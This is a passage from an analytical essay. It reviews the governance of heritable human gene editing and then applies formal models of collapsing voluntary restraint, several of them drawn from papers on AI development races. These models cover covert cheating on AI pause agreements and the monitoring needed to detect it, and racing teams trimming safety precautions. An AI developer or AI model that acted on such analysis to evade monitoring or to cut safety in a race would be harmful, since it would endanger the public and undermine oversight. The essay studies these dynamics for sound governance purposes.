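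The commission also wanted to limit the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no chance of producing an unaffected embryo. Such couples are rare. The commission estimated that India might have as many as 200 in which every child would inherit the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and that thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa could be at risk of passing on sickle-cell disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States might benefit.

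In July 2021 an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) published a governance framework for countries to adapt. It recommended a registry of trials and a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe research. The 2020 commission had also asked for a reporting mechanism. Either mechanism would have given He Jiankui's confidants somewhere to report his work. But WHO cannot inspect a clinic or punish its owner, so any report would still have to reach a national authority willing to act.

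### Rebrikov's plan and the 2023 summit

Denis Rebrikov, a Russian molecular biologist, made the first open challenge. In June 2019, seven months after the Hong Kong summit, he told *Nature* that he was considering a new attempt with CCR5, the gene He Jiankui had edited. He later turned to a gene linked to deafness. Galvin reported that by December Rebrikov was editing that gene in the laboratory and waiting for approval to start a pregnancy. The Russian health ministry said that clinical use would be "premature", and there is no public sign that he went ahead.

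The condemnation of He Jiankui had not deterred Rebrikov. Regulators at the ministry seem to have stopped him by refusing the permission he had asked for. The scientists' statements may still have mattered indirectly, because the ministry raised much the same objection. Rebrikov also announced his plan in advance, which gave the ministry time to respond, whereas He Jiankui had hidden his until after the twins were born.

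In March 2023 the organising committee of the third summit, in London, wrote that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", as BioNews reported. The earlier committees had called it "irresponsible". The new wording probably matters less than the committee's reasons. It said that nobody had established safety and efficacy before clinical use, and that "societal discussion and policy debate" had not concluded. The 2018 committee had not listed the lack of public agreement among the faults in He Jiankui's work, so the 2023 position was slightly stricter. But it had the same defect as the 2015 condition, because the committee did not say who could declare the debate finished.

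### What the law says

Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues reviewed the policies of 106 countries in *The CRISPR Journal* in 2020. They found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. No country expressly permitted it, and the other 31 had no policy that settled the question. The review counted guidelines and treaties as well as statutes, so some of the prohibitions may carry no penalty. As of November 2026, still no country had a law explicitly permitting the practice, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

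China's 2003 rules contained prohibitions but no penalties. Since March 2021, its criminal code has made implanting an edited embryo a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. China also extended its ethics rules, which had arguably covered only human subjects in hospitals, to all research institutes. The new rules may not cover private ventures, a gap that Joy Zhang of the University of Kent called her "biggest concern". By 2023, He Jiankui had left prison and set up a clinic to work on Duchenne muscular dystrophy. BioNews noted that the new ethics rules might not cover the clinic because it is an independent nonprofit, although the criminal law still applies to him.

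The American ban is much less direct. For about a decade, Congress has attached a clause to its yearly spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that involves gene-edited embryos. Nobody can lawfully run such a trial without going through the FDA, so the clause works as a ban. The clause does not cover laboratory research. A separate provision denies federal money to research that creates or destroys human embryos, but private funders can pay for such research.

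Hurlbut told Undark that the FDA clause has "held a line" and bought time for discussion. But Congress has to renew it with every budget. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill, and the full committee put it back a few weeks later. Manhattan Genomics, one of the new companies, said on its website that it was advocating for a revision.

South Africa briefly appeared to be moving the other way. Its 2024 national research ethics guidelines contained a section on heritable editing that some critics read as a step toward allowing it. Scientists, legal scholars, ethicists and patient advocates objected, and the council responsible withdrew the section in 2025. This is a rare documented case in which public criticism led to the withdrawal of a text that seemed to loosen the norm. The council has since said that neither the guidelines nor the country's health law authorises heritable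 editing as therapy. A public meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 reached no decision. The legal scholar Donrich Thaldar argued there that constitutionally protected reproductive autonomy should include heritable editing, so that the state would have to justify any restriction.

### The ten-year moratorium call

On 27 May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable gene editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). Bruce Levine, a past president of ISCT, said that researchers lack the tools to make such editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years".

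The three bodies have an interest in the pause because their members develop somatic treatments and could suffer from a backlash against edited babies, the same worry disclosed in the *Nature* comment of March 2015. They were also asking for a pause in work that few of their members do. The biologists who signed the 1974 letter gave up experiments of their own, whereas a maker of sickle-cell treatments loses nothing if other people stop editing embryos. The call may still be right, but it is little evidence of how well the signatories would keep to a pause that hurt them.

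The declaration's list of guardrails is its more useful part. The three bodies wanted stronger legal prohibitions, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to equipment and materials. These measures depend on gatekeepers rather than on the conscience of the person doing the editing. In *ISCT's Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, published in November 2025 after news reports about the companies, the three bodies asked regulators, funders, journal editors and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone working outside established frameworks.

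They also asked for safety data from several generations of non-human primates first. A rhesus macaque takes three or four years to mature, so such an experiment might well outlast the ten-year pause.

The Broad Institute already restricts the use of two newer techniques it licenses, base editing and prime editing, which change DNA without cutting both strands. It told Undark that its written licences "prohibit any use for human germline modification". Nonprofit institutions do not need a written licence for internal research, so the restriction applies mainly to companies. The institute can enforce it only where its patents apply and someone discovers the prohibited use.

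### The companies

NPR (2025) described Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, as the first company to announce that it would try to develop gene-edited babies. Its co-founder Cathy Tie said she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency". The company closed after about four months, following a dispute between its founders, partly over a separate entity of the same name in the Cayman Islands. It had produced no substantial intellectual property, and Tie told WIRED that she returned the investors' money.

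Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company, stopped work in late 2025. "We ran out of money," its chief executive, Chase Denecke, told WIRED, adding that he could not interest enough investors despite some promising laboratory results. The company had asked on its website why only the tall should have access to tall genes. Denecke had also talked about running trials on adults in Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical studies.

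Preventive, the best funded of the companies, emerged in October 2025 with $30 million. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman of OpenAI with his husband, Oliver Mulherin. It says it aims to find out whether the newest editing methods can safely correct serious genetic conditions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was working towards a first gene-edited baby and might experiment abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive denied this and said it was doing only pre-clinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*.

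In March 2026 Tie's next company, Origin Genomics, announced that it would work only in the United States, under independent ethics review, and that it was "solely focused on research". The company says it will study how to reduce mosaicism and detect stray edits, and will advance only when it meets "safety thresholds", which the announcement does not specify. Tie has said that her goal is to offer "a broad range of germline gene therapies". The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that she pointed to a legal route in state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to experimental treatments. The center calls this an "end-run" around the federal prohibitions. Stein reported that by September 2026 the company was saying that it may be time to reconsider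 the ban.

None of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy, which would breach the norm against clinical use. They are trying to change the norm or, in some cases, considering where it does not apply. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry of the company Nucleostream raised the idea of implanting edited embryos abroad, and said that with good funding "you could probably get this done" in 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, thought that month that the technology was three to five years from clinical use. The three gene-therapy bodies estimated that it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks. These estimates differ partly because Berry was estimating when the procedure could be done, while the three bodies were estimating when it could be known to be safe.

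Berry also told the meeting that there was not really any benefit in curing disease, because almost all couples can avoid it by screening their embryos, and that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. He is right that the medical market is tiny, if the estimate of a dozen American births a year is even roughly correct. A company that promises to treat only those couples will find it hard to repay $30 million, which is a reason to expect pressure to relax the promise later.

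### Egli's experiment and the "gentleman's agreement"

On 1 June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University posted *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the most careful American test so far of base editing in human embryos. The researchers targeted two well-studied sites, one in a gene that affects cholesterol and one that controls fetal haemoglobin, and had no plan to start a pregnancy. The two chromosomes carrying the targets were intact in all 117 cells from base-edited embryos. In only 23 cells from embryos edited with standard CRISPR, the researchers traced about two dozen chromosome breaks to the target sites.

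The other results were less encouraging. The team could check nine embryos for mosaicism at the cholesterol gene, and seven had it. One of the two guide molecules, which steer the editor to its target, also led it to 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites. At the worst site, about 37% of the DNA readings showed an edit. All 19 embryos that received the editor as RNA stopped developing early, while 8 of the 25 that received it as a protein reached a later stage. Jerabek and colleagues called clinical use "premature".

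*Nature* published the study on 9 September, with a finding that the preprint's title had ruled out. Base editing caused some large chromosomal deletions, though far fewer than CRISPR, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). Anyone who had lowered their estimate of the risk because of the June abstract would have had to raise it somewhat three months later. Egli said that it is "currently not possible" to edit embryos safely for patients, and that he expected the study to discourage inappropriate use.

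Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Dattaro that a kind of "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories, and that the Columbia team may have broken it. She called the work "a gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements". Egli disagreed, pointing out that the method had proved toxic, "which is not justified when you don't address a medical need". He also said that two kinds of review board had approved the work, the embryo donors had consented, and an independent ethicist had assessed the process.

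The charge fails under the 2015 summit statement, which endorsed laboratory research on embryos and ruled out using the modified cells to start a pregnancy. Egli's team did only laboratory research. The experiment was not new in kind either. Egli's laboratory had published CRISPR experiments on human embryos in 2020, and researchers in China had used base editing on embryos since 2017, in at least one case with an American collaborator. The experiment went against only the stricter request by Lanphier's group, which the summit committee had not adopted.

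Komor may still be describing a real expectation, since few American laboratories edit embryos and an unwritten expectation can be stricter than any published text. But people cannot easily tell who has accepted an unwritten expectation or what it forbids, so they will disagree about whether someone has broken it, as Komor and Egli did. Even critics of heritable editing do not agree that Egli crossed a line. The stem-cell biologist Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, supported a temporary moratorium on heritable use but not a ban on laboratory work like Egli's.

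A better reason for concern is who pays for such research. According to Dattaro, the preprint lists four funders: Genomic Prediction, a company that tests embryos for fertility patients; the New York Stem Cell Foundation; the Korean Fund for Regenerative Medicine; and a Czech research institute for chemistry and biochemistry. Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that the next stage will have support from Nucleus Genomics, which screens embryos for disease risks and for genes linked to height and intelligence. The company told Zimmer that it hopes to bring such technologies into clinical care as part of a "Genetic Optimization" package. Fyodor Urnov, who co-wrote a 2015 appeal to scientists to leave embryos alone, said the study gave "baby improvers" a how-to manual.

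The same month, a team led from the University of Cambridge published its own base-editing experiment on human embryos, to find out what the gene NANOG does in early development. The team worked under a licence from the British fertility regulator, and the university said that clinical use would be illegal in the UK. Nobody seems to have accused this team of breaking an agreement. In the United States, by contrast, universities usually send privately funded embryo research through ethics review, but no law requires them to. Scientists have less need of a voluntary agreement, and less to argue about, where a regulator has to approve each project.

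### What geneticists and the public think

Surveys give a rough idea of how much support the norm has, though the good ones are old. Armsby and colleagues surveyed 500 members of genetics societies in 2017, before the births, and published the results in *The CRISPR Journal* in 2019. About 57% supported basic research on germline editing, and 32% supported transferring edited embryos in clinical research. But 78% favoured therapeutic use at some point in the future, and fewer than one in ten favoured enhancement. So most of these geneticists accepted the restriction as temporary. The respondents volunteered for an online survey, so they may not represent their profession.

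Companies and investors prefer to cite public opinion. At the Berkeley meeting, Berry showed results from a Pew Research Center survey, published in 2020, in which majorities in all 20 countries surveyed approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth. Armstrong posted similar Pew results when he was looking for a company to invest in. Undark noted that majorities in 16 of the 20 countries also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Nobody could offer the treatment without that research, so people who gave both answers probably have not settled on a view of the practice as a whole. Neither result amounts to the "broad societal consensus" called for in 2015. A 2024 review of a decade of public engagement studies by a Dutch consortium, DNA Dialogues, found that participants tended to be highly educated and predominantly White.

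### Why there are no more known births

Baltimore and Lovell-Badge decline to credit their own statements for the absence of further attempts, which has several competing explanations. Foong's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* summarises a May 2025 talk in which the Stanford law professor Hank Greely gave three: the lack of a good use case, political resistance, and the lack of much money to be made. The $30 million that Preventive received a few months later weakens the third reason, but Bootstrap Bio's failure to find investors supports it. Foong also writes that work on human use "may be ongoing in secret". Nobody has independently examined even the three known children, whom He Jiankui describes as healthy.

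Law cannot be the whole explanation, because at least 31 countries had no clear prohibition in 2020 and no birth has come to light in any of them. But law has clearly changed what people do. Rebrikov waited for permission, and people at the new companies have discussed running trials in Honduras and the United Arab Emirates because they cannot run them at home.

Technical difficulty has probably deterred careful researchers more than anything else, since mosaicism remained unsolved from the March 2015 comment through Egli's 2026 paper. It did not deter He Jiankui, who went ahead with embryos that his own tests showed were imperfectly edited. The obstacles for someone like him are prison, the loss of a career and other people's refusal to help. Better techniques will remove careful researchers' reason to wait, leaving only those obstacles.

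The effect of the statements themselves is the hardest to isolate, but there is some evidence of it. Jerabek and colleagues compared their edits with the 2020 commission's criteria and wrote that neither would qualify for use in patients. In a 2026 column from Boston, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a journalist reported hearing from scientists who "secretly think" it is time to relax about editing embryos but are mostly too timid to say so publicly. If the column is accurate, scientists still want to avoid disapproval, but they agree less in private than they appear to in public, and a few respected people speaking first could make it much easier for others to follow.

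## Theory: why voluntary restraint becomes harder to keep

A formal model can vary one factor, such as the number of laboratories or the size of the penalty, while holding the others fixed. The models below differ in what makes restraint harder to keep. In some, the temptation to break an agreement grows. In others, only the number of people who could break it grows, and in one, only the date changes. All the worked numbers are illustrative, including those taken from published models.

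### Many people who could go ahead

Suppose n people are able to do something, and each independently has a chance p of doing it. They all refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person able to do the research has a 1% chance of breaking the agreement, the chance of at least one breach is about 10% among ten people and 63% among a hundred, even though nobody in the larger group is less scrupulous. A consensus statement may lower each person's chance, but cheaper techniques increase the number of people able to do the work. If a statement halves each person's chance to 0.5% while the number of able people triples to 300, the chance of at least one breach still rises from 63% to 78%. These figures assume that people decide independently. Where the same law or shortage of money holds everybody back, their choices are correlated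 and the true chance is lower.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that the problem arises even if everybody wants only the common good, so p is not just the share of reckless or greedy people. Suppose a project has a value v to the world, which nobody knows. Each person estimates v with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The project therefore happens whenever the highest estimate is positive, even if the average estimate is accurate. If v is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harmful project for a good one. The chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50% with four such people and 97% with twenty.

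The first remedy is to pool data and reasoning before anyone acts, though this can be dangerous if the dispute is about whether to publish something hazardous. People can also correct for the curse on their own, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than his estimate because winning suggests that he overestimated. In an example by Bostrom and colleagues where projects are as likely to be good as bad, the only person able to act should go ahead if they estimate the project's value at anything above zero. With two people able to act, the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1.

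Finally, people can defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote, whatever they privately believe. Bostrom and colleagues cite the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA as a case where scientists deferred to a group decision. Deferring to national law works less well, because the most permissive country then sets the limit for everyone. Bootstrap Bio's talk of trials in Honduras shows how a company might use this. A vote among those able to do the work could be biased towards its supporters, because people who thought the work was a bad idea may never have learned to do it.

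The same reasoning can block good work. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that leaking was wrong, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and admit that their principle might not have improved history overall. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that people who act alone already face punishment, lost funding and pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues reply that modern science rewards originality and being first, so the old bias against acting alone may have mostly disappeared. The objection to their principle is strongest where people can undo a mistake, and much weaker for a released organism or a heritable change, where one person who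 wrongly expects a good outcome can cause lasting harm.

The reverse of the curse occurs when every party must consent before anything happens. The most pessimistic party then decides, and good projects fail. The 2015 condition of "broad societal consensus" would have had this effect if read literally, and Alta Charo made a similar complaint.

### A steady risk that adds up

A norm can also fail because a small, constant risk adds up over time. If the chance of a breach is 2% every year, the chance of none in t years is 0.98^t, which falls to about one half after 34 years. A breach in year 34 need not mean that the norm had weakened. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) makes the same point about riots. If each street incident has a 10% chance of growing into a large riot, a town with one incident has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot. A city with ten incidents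 has only a 35% chance, even if its people are no more inclined to riot.

A norm has weakened only if the yearly risk of a breach has risen. At a constant yearly risk of 2%, the chance that a breach has occurred reaches 50% after about 34 years. If the risk starts at 2% but doubles every five years, that takes about 13 years. A single breach in year 13 could occur in either case, so it takes several breaches, with shrinking gaps between them, to tell the two apart. The number of people able to do the work also matters. If breaches double because twice as many laboratories are able to commit them, each laboratory is as likely to comply as before, though the public is less protected.

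The gene-edited twins from He Jiankui's project were born less than three years after the 2015 statement. The chance of a breach within three years is only 6% if the risk is a steady 2% a year, and 27% if it is 10%, so the annual risk was probably above 2% from the start. No other project is known to have produced a gene-edited birth in the eight years since. The chance of eight years without a breach is 85% at 2% a year and 43% at 10%. The record therefore fits a small, constant risk, and it could also fit a norm that became stronger after 2018. It can't establish that the norm against pregnancies has weakened, so evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the changes in wording between 2015 and 2018.

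### When the gain outgrows the penalty

The two models above take the chance of a breach as given. A deterrence model derives it from incentives. Someone who weighs only costs and benefits will refrain as long as

gain from a breach < chance of detection × penalty

Suppose the gain from a breach starts at 10 units, the penalty is 200, and the authorities detect 20% of breaches. The expected penalty is 40, so restraint looks secure. Now let the gain double every two years while the penalty and detection rate stay the same.

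| Year | Gain from a breach | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 20 | 10% |
| 4 | 40 | 20% |
| 6 | 80 | 40% |
| 8 | 160 | 80% |
| 10 | 320 | No chance is high enough |

Deterrence fails after year 4, although nobody has reduced the penalty or inspected less. Doubling either the penalty or the chance of detection would extend deterrence by only two years. To maintain it, the authorities would have to keep doubling one or the other, and the chance of detection cannot exceed 100%.

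Real gains seldom grow so regularly, and investors' interest in embryo editing has been uneven. People also misjudge both sides of the inequality. He Jiankui, for example, seems to have expected acclaim. China's 2021 criminal law raised the penalty, but longer prison sentences don't make secret clinics easier to find.

Timing matters too, because a discovery deters only if somebody can still respond to it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of two countries that pause AI development, builds this in. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time. Nobody fines a cheat who is caught. The other country just restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets the racing payoff of 1.0. If q is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth

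q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2

This equals the 2.5 from complying when q is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. So a fairly low chance of detection is enough to deter a government that calculates this way. But a reckless government that cheats anyway would still go undetected about two times in three, so this level of monitoring offers little protection against it.

In Gan's example, the trailing country would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up with its paused rival. The pause stops research on more capable systems, but both countries keep adding computing power. After two years the same secret programme would need only 5.7 months, so inspectors would have less than half as long to find it. From month 18.9, adequate monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.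 Verified safety research on both sides makes the pause more valuable, which in one variant delays the point to month 25.5.

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the mechanism is more general. An agreement can become harder to keep even while everyone complies, if it leaves people free to improve the tools needed to breach it. The 2015 gene-editing statement deliberately allowed such improvement when it encouraged laboratory work on embryos.

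### Restraint as a repeated bargain

Rivals who meet repeatedly may not need an outside penalty, because each can punish the other by ending the cooperation. Suppose each side holds back until either breaks the agreement, and then both race forever. In each round, a side gets C if both hold back, T if it alone breaks the agreement, and R if both race, where T > C > R. A payoff in the next round is worth a fraction d of the same payoff now, so d measures patience.

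Holding back forever is worth C + dC + d²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − d). Breaking the agreement brings T once and R in every later round, which adds up to T + dR/(1 − d). Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) shows that restraint pays if C ≥ (1 − d)T + dR, or

d ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

With Gan's payoffs, d must be at least 0.32. This equals the chance of detection above because both are the weight a potential cheat must put on the bad outcome to be deterred. If the prize for cheating rises from 3.2 to 5, the required patience rises to 0.625, and for a prize of 10 it is 0.83. A larger prize can therefore end cooperation even if the parties are as patient as before.

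The fraction d also has to include the chance that there will be a next round, because a breach that wins the contest for good can't be punished later. Someone who values next year at 90% of this year, but sees only a 60% chance that the contest will still be open, has an effective d of 0.54. That is enough to sustain restraint when the prize is 3.2, but not when it is 5.

This model suits companies and states better than it suits scientists. Other researchers could not sensibly punish He Jiankui by editing embryos of their own. They could refuse to work with him, but that is an ordinary penalty and belongs in the deterrence model.

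Rivals may also hold back because they share a danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a, its rival's progress lowers them at rate b, and safety advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. The model summarises the danger of a race in a single number, the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − g)(a − b), firms that start level with safety cannot keep to a safe pace together, because either would do better by racing. If it is above (1 − g)a, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by not always racing.

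With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the firms may end up in either depending on what they expect of each other. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. It therefore races, even though slowing down would reduce its payoff by only about 1.5%. Patience, faster progress on safety and higher risk all favour pacing. Restraint can therefore collapse when the danger comes to look smaller, whether because of good evidence or because nothing bad has happened for a while.

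Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival releases a product, a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone reacts. In the middle range of risk, pacing can last if the delay in seeing a rival's progress is short, but it fails once the delay passes a certain length.

Greater danger does not always help sustain restraint in Gan's model, because the punishment for cheating is to restart the race, which is itself dangerous. If racing ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leading country would at first rather let the other cheat than restart the race. The threat is then empty, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't need such a threat when the risk is high, because each already wants to avoid a race. The effect of greater danger therefore depends largely on whether a winner would be able to enjoy the prize.

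### Races that wear down precautions

Rivals can keep a promise in name while gradually cutting back on the precautions it requires. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ, so when µ is small, cutting corners matters more than skill. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

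Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the gain is xse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if it was going to win anyway, which is x/n. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, at

s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and five teams at 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity brings two teams back to full safety and five teams to 0.4. Each team chooses sensibly given what the others do, and the erosion needs no cheat.

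More information makes this race more dangerous. If the two teams in the example know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where visibility helps, firms learn whether a rival is still holding back. Armstrong and colleagues model a single race with no agreement to enforce, and the teams learn who is ahead. An inspection regime that revealed compliance without revealing how close the race is would get the benefit of visibility and avoid most of the added danger, although the two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice.

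One participant's restraint achieves rather little in such a contest. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, starts from a scenario in which three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only part of the way. The common rule on speed lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4%, while making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers it only to 54%. The 75% is an input to the scenario, so the difference between the policies is more informative than the percentages themselves.

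People inside the industry describe the same pressure. The 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the head of Anthropic warned of a commercially driven "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing towards superintelligence and pausing, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. In the model, their choice depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about the technology.

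### Norms as expectations

Many people follow a rule mainly because others do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri treats a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they expect most others to follow it, and expect others to think they should. On this account, a norm can collapse when people's expectations of each other change, even if nobody changes their mind about the conduct itself.

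Granovetter's threshold model shows how suddenly this can happen. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before he does. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody follows. An observer would call the first crowd radical and the second law-abiding, although only one person's threshold differs.

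If a share r of people acts in one period, the share that acts in the next is F(r), the share whose threshold is r or lower. The process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Above that, the number jumps to nearly 100. A survey that measured only the average attitude would not detect this jump.

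To apply the model to research, imagine ten clinics that can edit embryos, with thresholds from 1 to 10. None will go first, so all comply. If an outsider openly produces an edited child and goes unpunished, the first clinic follows, then the second, and eventually all ten. If he goes to prison instead, and this makes each clinic wait for one more example than before, the thresholds run from 2 to 11 and no clinic follows. A secret breach has no effect on the other clinics, so publicizing a breach can do harm if punishment does not follow.

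The years since 2018 look more like the version with punishment, but if some scientists do privately favour relaxing the norm, the thresholds may be lower than people's public conduct suggests. In a small research field, it also matters who moves first. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man will join when half the crowd has joined. Only 48 of 100 have, but 15 of his 20 friends are among them. If he counts each friend twice, he gets 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

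### Telling the explanations apart

These models are compatible, and several may apply to one agreement. They do, however, lead one to expect different things in the record.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Many independent deciders | Breaches rise with the number of people able to do the work, and those responsible sincerely expect good results |
| Accumulated exposure | Breaches arrive at a steady average rate, with no trend in the gaps between them |
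| Deterrence | Breaches are secret, and concentrate where rewards have grown or detection is poor |
| Repeated bargain | Parties abandon restraint together after one defects, or as a decisive prize comes within reach |
| Race | Precautions shrink as rivals multiply or draw level, often through reinterpretation or revision of the text |
| Thresholds | A long quiet period ends in a cluster of open breaches after one visible, unpunished case |

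He Jiankui's project fits several rows of the table because he was unusually optimistic about the benefits, worked in secret and hoped to build a business. No cluster of similar projects followed, which counts against a threshold collapse so far. The companies of 2025 and 2026 are harder to place, since they have mostly asked for the rules to change instead of breaking them. Growing rewards would explain that, but so would a sincere belief that the benefits now outweigh the risks.

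### What conditional commitments can repair

A conditional commitment is a promise that binds only if a stated event occurs or if others do the same. It is most useful where each party would hold back if it could count on the others to do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, firms can keep to the safe path if each promises to pace while the other paces and to race otherwise. A conditional promise also protects the party that makes it, by letting it stop waiting once it detects a breach. In Gan's model of two countries, one that keeps waiting while the other advances gets a payoff of only 0.6, less than the 1.0 from an open race.

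A conditional promise cannot help if a party prefers to race whatever the others do, and it does not bind an outsider who never made it. Somebody must also be able to tell whether the condition holds. A promise to pause while a rival pauses does little if the rival can work in secret. Nobody could tell whether the 2015 condition of societal consensus had been met, either. Penalties can partly make up for these weaknesses. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a short race in which developers can go their own way or enter an agreement with penalties for breaking it. The results were good for society in every scenario considered, whether peers or an institution imposed the penalties. But most scientific statements have no such penalty.

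Making restraint conditional can also make an agreement more fragile. Suppose ten companies each promise to hold back only while all the others do, and each has a 2% chance of lapsing in a given year. The chance that at least one lapses, which releases all the others, is 18% a year, and the agreement has an even chance of collapsing within about three and a half years. If it instead takes two lapses in the same year to release the others, the chance of collapse falls to under 2% a year. But one company could then cheat without losing the others' restraint, which may be unacceptable where a single breach could do irreversible harm.

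## Laboratory experiments on promises, punishment and the spread of violations

Formal models rest on assumptions about how people respond to temptation, promises and penalties. Economists can observe these responses by paying volunteers to play a game in which restraint costs money, usually a version of the public goods game. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) gave each of four players 20 tokens, worth real money, and asked how many they wanted to put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including the player who gave it.

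The group receives 1.6 tokens for each token given, but the giver gets back only 0.4, so a player always earns more by keeping a token. If all four give everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If nobody gives, each has 20. A player who keeps everything while the other three give everything ends up with 44, and the others get 24. A research pause has the same structure if each laboratory would gain from doing the work, but all would prefer nobody doing it to everybody doing it.

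### Cooperation with and without fines

The players were 112 students in Zurich. Over ten rounds without penalties, students who kept the same partners gave an average of 7.5 tokens a round, but only 3.2 in the last, when 53% gave nothing. When the researchers reshuffled the groups every round, students gave an average of 1.9 tokens in the last round, and 75% gave nothing. Giving usually declines in such experiments. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve similar experiments in which players began by giving 40 to 60% of their tokens, and 73% of the 1,042 players gave nothing in the final round.

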